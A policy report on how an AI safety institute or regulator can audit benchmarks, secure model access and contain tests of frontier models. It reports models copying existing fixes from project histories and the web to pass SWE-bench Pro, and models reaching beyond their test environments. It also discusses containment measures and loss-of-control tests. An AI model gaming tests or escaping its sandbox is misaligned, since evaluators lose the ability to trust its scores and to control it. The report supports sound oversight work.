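The 88.2% is the figure most likely to mislead a regulator. It depends on the researchers' own decision to treat hallucination as a component of manipulation, which they had to make because the Code doesn't link its capabilities and propensities to the four risks. Without hallucination, the share drops to about 34%. The judge also applied the hallucination label loosely, usually counting an MMLU question as a test of hallucination simply because a model could get the fact wrong.

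The zeros for evading oversight, self-replication and AI research are more reliable, and there were also zeros for colluding and for coming into conflict with other AI models. The LLM judge missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the human experts had given, so it could have missed a few relevant questions, but probably not hundreds.

Some of its other labels look wrong. It put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number under hallucination. This result is odd for a set of hard expert questions and suggests that the judge automatically applied a group of labels together. An institute that uses an LLM for mapping should read some of the items in every large category before relying on the totals.

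The choice of benchmarks limits the finding more than the labelling does. The six are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers had removed coding tests, which might have shown something about a model's ability to do AI research. They acknowledge that they studied the benchmarks developers tend to publicise, and that outside groups such as METR and Apollo run more specialised, often confidential, evaluations. The paper's zeros therefore show that a company can't use the usual scores to demonstrate compliance, though someone may have built a test for loss of control.

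### What newer suites add

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks chosen for their relevance to the EU's four risks. They gave each item to 18 models in its original wording, then in several reworded versions, and finally inside an invented workplace scenario with documents and earlier conversation.

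This suite covers loss of control only thinly. Of the 12,039 responses graded by both of its LLM judges, 550 concerned loss of control and 6,605 concerned manipulation. This count excludes answers that a fixed rule could mark. The dashboard's description of loss of control includes deception, power-seeking and misalignment, but not self-replication or AI research. Its basic score also measures propensity rather than capability. Users can factor in capability with a slider, but the slider uses a general intelligence index, and a high score on that index can't show whether a model could copy itself to another server.

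A regulator that adopted the suite would also have to decide how to summarise its results. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The small model Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 72 to 36. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is uneven across the four risks and say the dashboard isn't meant to certify compliance.

Vanschoren had reached a similar view in 2025, describing cybersecurity tests as quite mature and tests of manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. The study's one example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI agent completes half the time. It measures autonomy and doesn't show whether an agent would hide what it is doing. Models have also exceeded the range it can measure reliably, and METR's *Task-Completion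 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The newer suites have narrowed the gap, mainly by testing how models behave under pressure or when asked for something harmful. An institute still can't assume that a ready-made public suite covers the capabilities that scored zero in *Bench-2-CoP*.

### Reading the items by hand

Once a benchmark seems relevant, someone has to check that its items work. The most careful public audits cover coding and mathematics, where right answers should be easy to establish. These audits matter to regulators because the EU can use capability benchmarks to classify models, and OpenAI uses coding results in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework.

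SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair or extend code from real software projects, using automatic checks to determine whether each attempt succeeded. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 to fix problems in an earlier one, and developers used it widely to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

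OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there could be more faulty tasks among those OpenAI didn't examine.

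OpenAI later found similar problems in the successor, SWE-bench Pro. It analysed models' attempts and the records of their failures, found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If that share holds for the 731 public tasks, about 220 of them are flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real projects, which left them too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI's own models compete on these tests, so an audit by someone without a stake in the rankings would be more credible.

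Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Safety questions usually have less clear-cut answers than mathematics problems, so there is little reason to expect them to have fewer errors.

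Errors on this scale could change the outcome of a legal test. Suppose the institute adopts 100 cyber tasks, and 30 of them reject even a correct solution. A model that can solve 60% of sound tasks will solve 42 of the other 70 and score 42%, below the legal limit of 50%. A model would have to solve at least 51 of the 70 sound tasks, or 73%, to exceed that limit, so the regulator would be enforcing a much higher limit than the one in the law.

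Other faults push scores up. Suppose all 100 tasks are solvable, but 20 leave the solution where the agent can find it. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks without finding the solutions will get those 20 and 32 of the other 80. It scores 52%, and its developer faces an unwarranted restriction.

An audit has to look for both checks that are too strict and tasks that models pass for the wrong reason. Reviewing only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, is an efficient way to find the first kind of fault but cannot find the second. If the institute deletes only the faulty tasks it finds this way, every correction will raise scores. It should therefore also inspect a random sample of the whole benchmark, including tasks that models pass. Even if 60 random tasks show no faults, up to about 5% of the benchmark could still be faulty.

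It is also better for the institute to finish the audit before testing and to write down how it will handle faults found later. If it drops tasks after seeing a model's score, the developer will suspect that it chose which ones to drop to get the result it wanted. The simplest rule is probably that reviewers who don't know the scores decide whether a task is faulty and, if it is, the institute rescores every model without it.

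### Checking difficulty

The difficulty of a benchmark matters more for a legal limit than for a ranking. If the limit is 50% and 50 of the 100 cyber tasks are so easy that every model solves them, a model needs only one more success to exceed it. Adding 50 impossible tasks to a good set would make the limit harder to exceed. A 50% limit is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of tasks.

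Trial runs with models of different strengths will quickly show which tasks even a very weak model solves and which tasks no model solves. The institute can remove the very easy tasks, unless real attackers would also face such easy targets. If no model solves a task, a human expert should attempt it to find out whether it is hard or broken.

The institute also has to allow for how quickly models improve. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. An agency that chose a benchmark because top models scored only 23% could find that it had little room left to measure improvement by the time the agency finished consulting the industry.

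### Contamination, and who gets to see the items

Contamination favours the developer on a safeguard test, because a model may have learned to refuse the well-known harmful prompts while still answering similar ones. On a test of dangerous ability, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer has good reason to point it out.

One check is to reword the items and see whether the score falls. In the suite by Emmerson and colleagues, rewording changed the average score of each of the 18 models by less than four points. The workplace scenarios had a much larger effect on some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original items, 69 on the reworded ones and 52 in the scenarios (lower scores mean more harmful behaviour). Light rewording may be too weak to detect a model that has learned the general form of a test.

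Rewriting can also change what an item measures. A human reader compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only four of eight paraphrases did. These samples are too small for precise rates, but an institute that rewrites items should have people check them, particularly where small changes in tone affect whether a request is harmful.

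Models can also find answers during the test itself. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, checked SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 in its strongest setting, the model had looked up the existing fix in the project's records or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score fell by a similar amount. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, dropped the benchmark after finding some models copying solutions from project histories. Evaluators can catch this by reading the logs of successful attempts.

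An institute can reduce contamination by controlling who sees the items, but each choice has a cost.

| Items | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can repeat the test and look for errors | Models may have trained on them | Early screening; checking scores that a developer has reported |
| Secret | Models are less likely to have seen them | Few people can find the errors; running them on a developer's servers may expose them | Decisions to restrict a model |
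| Fresh, written after the model's training ended | The model can't have trained on them | Expensive, and perhaps harder or easier than older items | Confirming a surprising or disputed score |

Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks because they could read the tasks. Well-known public sets have had error rates of 30% or 42%, so the institute would be rash to assume that a secret set is free of errors because nobody has complained about it. It should pay independent experts to audit the set in confidence.

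NIST's blind-data programme, AI Technology Evaluation, is an early attempt to run secret tests as a public service. In its road map of 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of volunteers. Data providers hand over an unpublished dataset with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on those datasets in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty but keep the data hidden.

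This arrangement removes a conflict of interest, because the body that marks the test neither sells benchmarks nor develops the models. It could also let a hospital or police force contribute realistic material that it could never publish. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

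The programme is still very small for a regulatory tool. It began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests concern quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum computing), genomics and events in videos. NIST describes all three as image analysis, and none is a safety test. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but it has set no dates for its four phases of growth, and it warns against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new ones. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model can stay away. A regulator that copied the design would need a legal power or a firm agreement with the developer to test such a model.

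A technical method may eventually protect both the developer and the tester. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announce a pilot at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. The name suggests that the developer wouldn't see the test and the tester wouldn't see inside the model. This would help where a private company owns the test, but it wouldn't show whether the test items are any good.

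### Building what is missing

By this stage the institute knows which parts of the legal question no existing benchmark covers. For the EU's risks, these are likely to include several loss-of-control capabilities. Bench-2-CoP suggests either one large benchmark designed around the Code of Practice or a collection of specialised ones. The collection seems better suited to a regulator, because the regulator can replace a cyber test that is no longer useful without affecting its biology results, and specialists can write each part.

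DualChem shows one way to divide the work between government and a company. The US government chose chemistry, Scale had experts write the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The team chose ambiguous questions because earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government should still analyse the results and make the decisions. That is sensible, but the agency also needs enough expertise to notice if the company has built the wrong test.

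Not every model needs every test. Vanschoren proposes tiers, much as AISI did. All general-purpose models would go through a cheap first round that covers general ability and early signs of manipulation or loss of control. Only models that exceed a set level of ability, show a warning sign or are meant for high-risk uses would go on to the expensive tests.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

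FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, show how quickly a good benchmark can become too easy. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The later score comes from the corrected version, which has 43 problems. Most of the rise is surely real, but these two scores can't show its exact size, because the 2025 model might have scored somewhat higher or lower on the corrected version.

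That uncertainty is tolerable for a mathematician but not for a regulator with a fixed limit, since changing the tasks may change which models are legal. Vanschoren suggests that enforcement authorities review safety benchmarks about every six months, with a group of experts from several fields adding new benchmarks and phasing out old ones. At that pace, a new version could well appear during an investigation.

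The institute can compare two versions of a test by keeping some tasks, called anchor items, unchanged in both. Suppose version 1 of the cyber test has 100 tasks. For version 2, the institute keeps 40 of them as anchors and replaces the other 60. It runs an older model, A, on both versions and a new model, B, on version 2 only.

| | 40 anchor tasks | 60 tasks only in version 1 | 60 tasks only in version 2 | Score on version 1 | Score on version 2 |
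|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 solved (60%) | 36 solved (60%) | 18 solved (30%) | 60% | 42% |
| Model B | 28 solved (70%) | not run | 24 solved (40%) | unknown | 52% |

B did better than A on the anchors, solving 70% of them to A's 60%. B's new score of 52% is lower than A's old score of 60% because the new tasks are harder, so comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that B is weaker. If the regulator kept its limit at 50%, model A would be over the limit on version 1 and under it on version 2, although the model hadn't changed.

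To convert the limit, the institute can compare odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Model A's odds are 24/16 = 1.5 on the anchors and 18/42 = 0.43 on the new tasks, so its odds on the anchors are 3.5 times as high. Model B's odds are 28/12 = 2.33 and 24/36 = 0.67, also a ratio of 3.5. A model exactly at the old limit solves half of the anchors, so its odds there are 1. Its odds on the new tasks should be 1/3.5, which corresponds to solving about 22% of them. On version 2 it would solve 20 anchors and about 13 new tasks, so the equivalent limit is roughly 33%, and both models are over it.

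Real results will be less tidy than this example, so the institute should use more than two models and enough anchors that chance has little effect on the ratio. The anchors also have to be representative of the old test. If the institute had kept only the 40 easiest tasks, model A would have done better on them than on version 1 overall, and the conversion would be wrong.

Leaked anchors are a more serious danger because anchors stay in use longest. Suppose a third model solves 36 of the 40 anchors but only 24 of the 60 new tasks. Its odds ratio is 9/0.67, or 13.5, far above the 3.5 for the other two models. Most likely, the third model had already seen the anchors. The institute should then exclude them when scoring that model and choose new ones for the next version. Replacing some anchors at every update will reduce the damage from a leak.

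The law has to allow for these changes. If a statute fixes the limit at 50% and names no version, the regulator may have no power to apply the equivalent limit of 33% on a later version. It would be safer for the law to define the limit as the level of ability that 50% represented on version 1, and to let the institute publish the equivalent score for each later version before anyone takes the test.

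An institute should retire a benchmark when repairs no longer help, for example because contamination is widespread or an audit finds more faults than the institute has the resources to fix. A benchmark can also become obsolete, for example if hospitals replace the kind of network that the cyber tasks imitate.

Saturation is less clear-cut, because its effect depends on how the benchmark is used. If every new model scores 98%, the EU can't use the benchmark to rank them, but a regulator with a limit of 50% could still use it to show that they all exceed the limit. The government may then want to check whether the limit still identifies the models it was worried about. A safeguard test needs harder items when scores approach 100%, since the few remaining failures may be the ones that matter most.

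After retiring a benchmark, the institute should keep the tasks, the scoring software and the logs for as long as anyone can challenge a decision based on them. It could also publish the secret items that aren't dangerous in themselves, since they would have no further value as a test and outsiders could then check them for errors.

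## Securing access, independent testers and a safe test environment

The institute in the invented case has its 100 cyber tasks but can't run them yet because the developer hasn't released the model. The kind of access the institute gets determines what it can find out. Testing the finished product can show how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but the legal limit concerns what the model can do with them off.

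### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's inner workings and lets them fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. With white-box access, testers can also see and change the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

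Regulators also have questions about the company that they couldn't answer even with complete access to the model. It may be more useful for them to sort access by what the tester can use or inspect.

| Access to | Questions it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does the product refuse harmful requests, as the company claims? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
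| A version with safeguards removed | Does the model exceed a limit on dangerous ability? | Whether the released product is safe |
| Internal tools, records and staff | Did the company test properly and report honestly? | What the model can do, unless testers can also run it |
| The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Could further training or tampering bring out a hidden ability? | How the model behaves inside a finished product |
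| The hosting infrastructure | Which version did the company run, and how well does it protect it? | Whether the model's abilities are dangerous |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access a deployed system the same way its users do, for example through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. More access isn't always better, because a tester who bypasses the product's filters is no longer testing what the public uses.

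To test whether a model exceeds a limit on dangerous ability, testers need at least a version with the safeguards removed, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word and, for short answers, calculate how often the dangerous answer would appear. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reveal. Charnock and colleagues base their case for deeper access on earlier research and discussions with experts, so they can't say how often deeper access would change a regulator's finding.

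Testers also need information about the model, such as the company's own results and logs, which could show whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a careless test. Companies sometimes offer much less. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is easy for a company to make, but a regulator can't check it without seeing those results.

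Time is often the tightest constraint. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model until its release, so the authority should repeat a small part of the test on the final version.

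Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels. They suggest the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models, and the middle, grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in ability. The highest level gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and its suggested uses include releases that depend on the test result, as in the invented case. They believe their levels match the Code's standards for "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what those standards mean in practice.

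### The EU's power to demand access

The AI Office's power to evaluate models would be of little use if providers could choose what to show it. Articles 2 to 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what the Commission can demand and whom it can appoint to do the testing.

Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the conditions, the time limit, and the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time).

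Throughput can determine whether a test is feasible. If the institute in the invented case makes ten attempts at each of its 100 tasks and each attempt takes two hours, the attempts take 2,000 hours in total. With five running at once, they take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days of continuous running. Repeating the run with the safeguards on brings the total to about 33 days, which is longer than 20 business days. With 50 attempts at once, both runs together take 80 hours. A provider could therefore obstruct the test with a slow connection, without refusing any request. Article 2 addresses this by requiring providers to remove technical or other constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

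The Commission's access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It may cover APIs, internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording doesn't limit it to that. But it would struggle to justify demanding the weights if it only wanted to know whether a chatbot refuses certain requests.

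The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps secret test items out of the provider's records, where they might end up in training data, and prevents the company from seeing what the regulator is looking for. But companies also use logs to detect intruders and misbehaving models. If the Commission has logging disabled, it should keep its own complete record to detect problems during the test and to support its finding if the provider disputes it.

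Article 3 deals with the independence of the outside experts the Commission may appoint. The Commission has to take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

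The last item presumably guards against experts coming to depend on the Commission for work. These are factors to weigh, so an evaluator that worked for the same provider eight months ago isn't automatically excluded. A strict ban would be simpler to enforce, but it might rule out many qualified people, since several of the best-known evaluators have tested models for developers.

Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission has to assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. A provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection is clearly proven, if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if security lapses. (The regulation contains what looks like a drafting slip here. The ground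 for dismissal refers to objections under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5.)

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call, and may use the applicants to build a standing list. It can later choose experts from that list without a new selection. It can also use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel, which is probably the quickest route in an urgent case.

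Appointing evaluators from the panel creates its own conflict of interest, because the panel can issue the alerts that lead to evaluations. An expert who voted for an alert about a model may find it hard to test that model with an open mind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to check whether an appointment as evaluator would affect a member's current work for the panel and, if so, to give that work to someone else. This rule protects the panel's work rather than the evaluation, so the Commission would be wise to appoint a member who had no part in the alert.

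### Access by agreement

UK AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for access that the Commission can demand. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release tests and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

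*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests after release and in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Voluntary cooperation has given CAISI the kind of access it needs to measure dangerous abilities. The count doesn't show how long the tests lasted or whether any developer changed its plans because of them.

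This approach is weak because access can stop. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it hadn't lost access altogether, but it had no legal power to demand access.

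A written agreement can reduce this problem a little. It could specify the model version, the throughput and the length of the test, much as an EU access decision does. It could also let the institute announce that a company has refused access, which would put some pressure on the company. By contrast, CBS News reports that under the new American framework for testing before release, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part.

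The two institutes also differ greatly in size. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are roughly consistent because Transformer also counts $5 million from a government loan, which brings the American total for the year to $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

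Transformer also points out that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This fits the gap in resources but doesn't prove that the American tests were worse. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

### Who should do the testing

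A regulator can have a public institute run the tests, appoint outside experts, rely on auditors or evaluators inside the company, or check the developer's own work. Each option trades off independence, skill, cost and speed.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute's staff | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Strong where the institute can recruit specialists | Permanent public cost; fast once the team and tools exist |
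| Experts the regulator appoints | Good, if the regulator checks their contracts | Can match the question closely | Public cost for each case; slow without a standing list |
| Licensed auditors | Weaker if the developer chooses and pays them | Depends on what the licence requires | Developer can bear the cost; suited to regular checks |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Can gain deep knowledge of one company | Slow to arrange, then able to react quickly |
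| The developer | None | Knows the model best | Cheapest and fastest |

The developer can start testing a model while still training it, which outsiders cannot easily do. The developer's results are a sensible starting point, but they are weak evidence that the model is safe.

A public institute has no model to sell, but it answers to politicians. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, citing coordination problems. The move might give their findings more influence, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to believe an announcement that a favoured company's model is safe. Fixed terms for an institute's leaders and a duty to publish at least a summary of results would help.

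#### Licensed auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) bases its definition of an audit of an advanced AI developer on audits in established industries. Outsiders would use secure access to non-public information to verify the company's claims and check its systems and practices against standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

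Lawmakers have begun to take up AI audits, with an audit requirement in Illinois from 2028 and an auditor registry in California. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee auditors. Transformer reports that the draft would require the most advanced developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

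A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but an auditor may still lose a client by writing a harsh report. A regulator could address this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. It could also require a developer that dismisses its auditor to explain why.

The EU is also working out how to judge the quality of the outside evaluators that providers hire. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would get scores for their qualifications and for their independence, including financial and managerial independence. The Commission stated in its invitation that the workshop did not cover the experts it may appoint itself, so an evaluator with a good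 score could still fail the checks under Article 3.

#### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This could help answer questions about a company's conduct, since evaluators can ask engineers what happened and read the records.

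Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of banking regulators, who keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because banks can't dismiss their inspectors, while AP notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

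Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If the Commission wanted to appoint Accenture to test an Anthropic model, these business ties would count against the firm.

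OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal to a regulator, since an employee's remark may be the first sign that a company's records are incomplete. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

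The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces an online AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. It asks how long evaluators should stay, what they should be free to publish and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact a report. It also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators, and whether evaluators need rotation or cooling-off periods. Rotation makes sense because an evaluator who spends a year among a company's engineers may start to share their assumptions, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

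For now, embedded evaluators are probably most useful to a regulator for finding leads and checking a company's records. To restrict a model, a regulator needs testers whom the company can't dismiss, such as a public institute or appointed experts. Either can adopt Apollo Research's rule of excluding staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test.

### Keeping the test contained

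Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that a model under test had reached beyond its test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A public institute runs the same risk when it removes a model's safeguards and asks it to break into computers. It should settle at least four things before the first such test.

When an institute tests a model through an API, the model runs on the developer's servers, while the tools it controls run on the institute's machines. Those machines need one outside connection to exchange prompts and answers with the model. The institute should block all other network traffic, including routes that seem harmless, such as software downloads, and check the block by running an ordinary program that tries to connect to the outside. The imitation hospital networks should contain no real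 addresses or passwords that an agent could use elsewhere.

The institute could close the last connection as well only by running the model on its own machines. It would then hold the weights and have to protect them from thieves or foreign governments that might want to steal them. Testing at the developer's premises avoids moving the weights, but the institute then depends on the developer's barriers to contain the agent.

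Agents may run overnight, so a named person should always be on duty with the authority to cut the connection without asking a superior or the developer. An automatic cut-off should act first if the agent contacts an unexpected address. The developer may also want the power to stop the test, and there are good safety reasons to grant it. But a developer could abuse that power when a test is going badly, so the parties should agree in advance that the developer must justify any interruption and that the institute keeps the results collected before it.

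Liability is harder to settle, because the institute and the developer may blame each other if an agent damages a stranger's computer. One reasonable split would make the institute responsible for its network and tools, and the developer responsible for faults in what it supplied, such as an undisclosed internet connection. The agreement should also specify who warns the victim and how soon. It can divide the cost between the institute and the developer, but the victim's rights will depend on national law.

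Finally, the institute has to protect the weights, the test items and the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that security for remote evaluations has to protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, encrypted file transfers, document rooms on the developer's premises and records of who opened which file. Some newer technical methods are less convenient, such as secure enclaves (sealed computing environments), which still require all parties to be online at the same time.

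The results may need stronger protection than the questions. A question about how to make a nerve agent is dangerous only if someone answers it. If a model without safeguards answers correctly, the log contains the recipe. Chemists who grade such answers need to see them, but the staff who manage the cyber tests don't. The institute should also delete any version of the model it has fine-tuned once that version is no longer needed as evidence.

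The Commission is preparing to take on these duties itself. It is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites a report by Heise. The Commission would not give details of the models involved. With its own facility, it could run secret test items without showing them to the provider and would depend less on what companies report. It could use Article 2 to obtain the weights, but it would first have to convince itself, and probably the providers, that it can keep them safe.

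## Running the tests to a recognised measurement standard

The institute in the invented case has its 100 cyber tasks, a version of the model without safeguards and a sealed network to run it in. If the score leads to a restriction, the developer will ask whether the institute tested the model competently, and the two sides will need a standard to settle that question. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can show that it follows an international standard and that an outside assessor has checked its work. AI testers have three main documents to rely on, but these cover only part of what a regulator does.

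### Three documents and their gaps

CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, came out on 30 January 2026, and the International Network completed its own guide that July. The third document is Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network guide | Appendix 3 of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
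| Whom it binds | Nobody | Nobody | Model providers that sign the Code |
| What it asks for | A stated purpose, a documented test procedure, measures of uncertainty, cautious claims | Separate items for tuning and scoring, full logs, human checks on LLM judges | Valid and reproducible evaluations, state-of-the-art elicitation, independent outside evaluators |
| What it leaves out | Kinds of evaluation other than automated benchmarks | Interpreting results; tests of agents, safeguards and propensities; human uplift studies | Which tests to run, how many attempts to make and what score is acceptable |

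The International Network cited the NIST document as an initial public draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed. A regulator can use it as a checklist, but a developer's lawyers could rightly object that it isn't a settled standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations and was open for public comment until 6 October.

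The NIST draft and the Network's guide agree on most points, but this is weaker support than it would be if the two were independent. The Network built on the draft, and NIST had already said in February that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

The Network's guide covers automated tests that someone else has built, but it excludes work that matters a great deal to a regulator. In the invented case, the institute is testing an agent, will repeat the tests with safeguards on, may need an uplift study to show that criminals would benefit, and has to interpret the score to reach a finding. The guide excludes all four activities, although the Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). AISI says the Network's members will next work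 on shared practices, with particular attention to agents.

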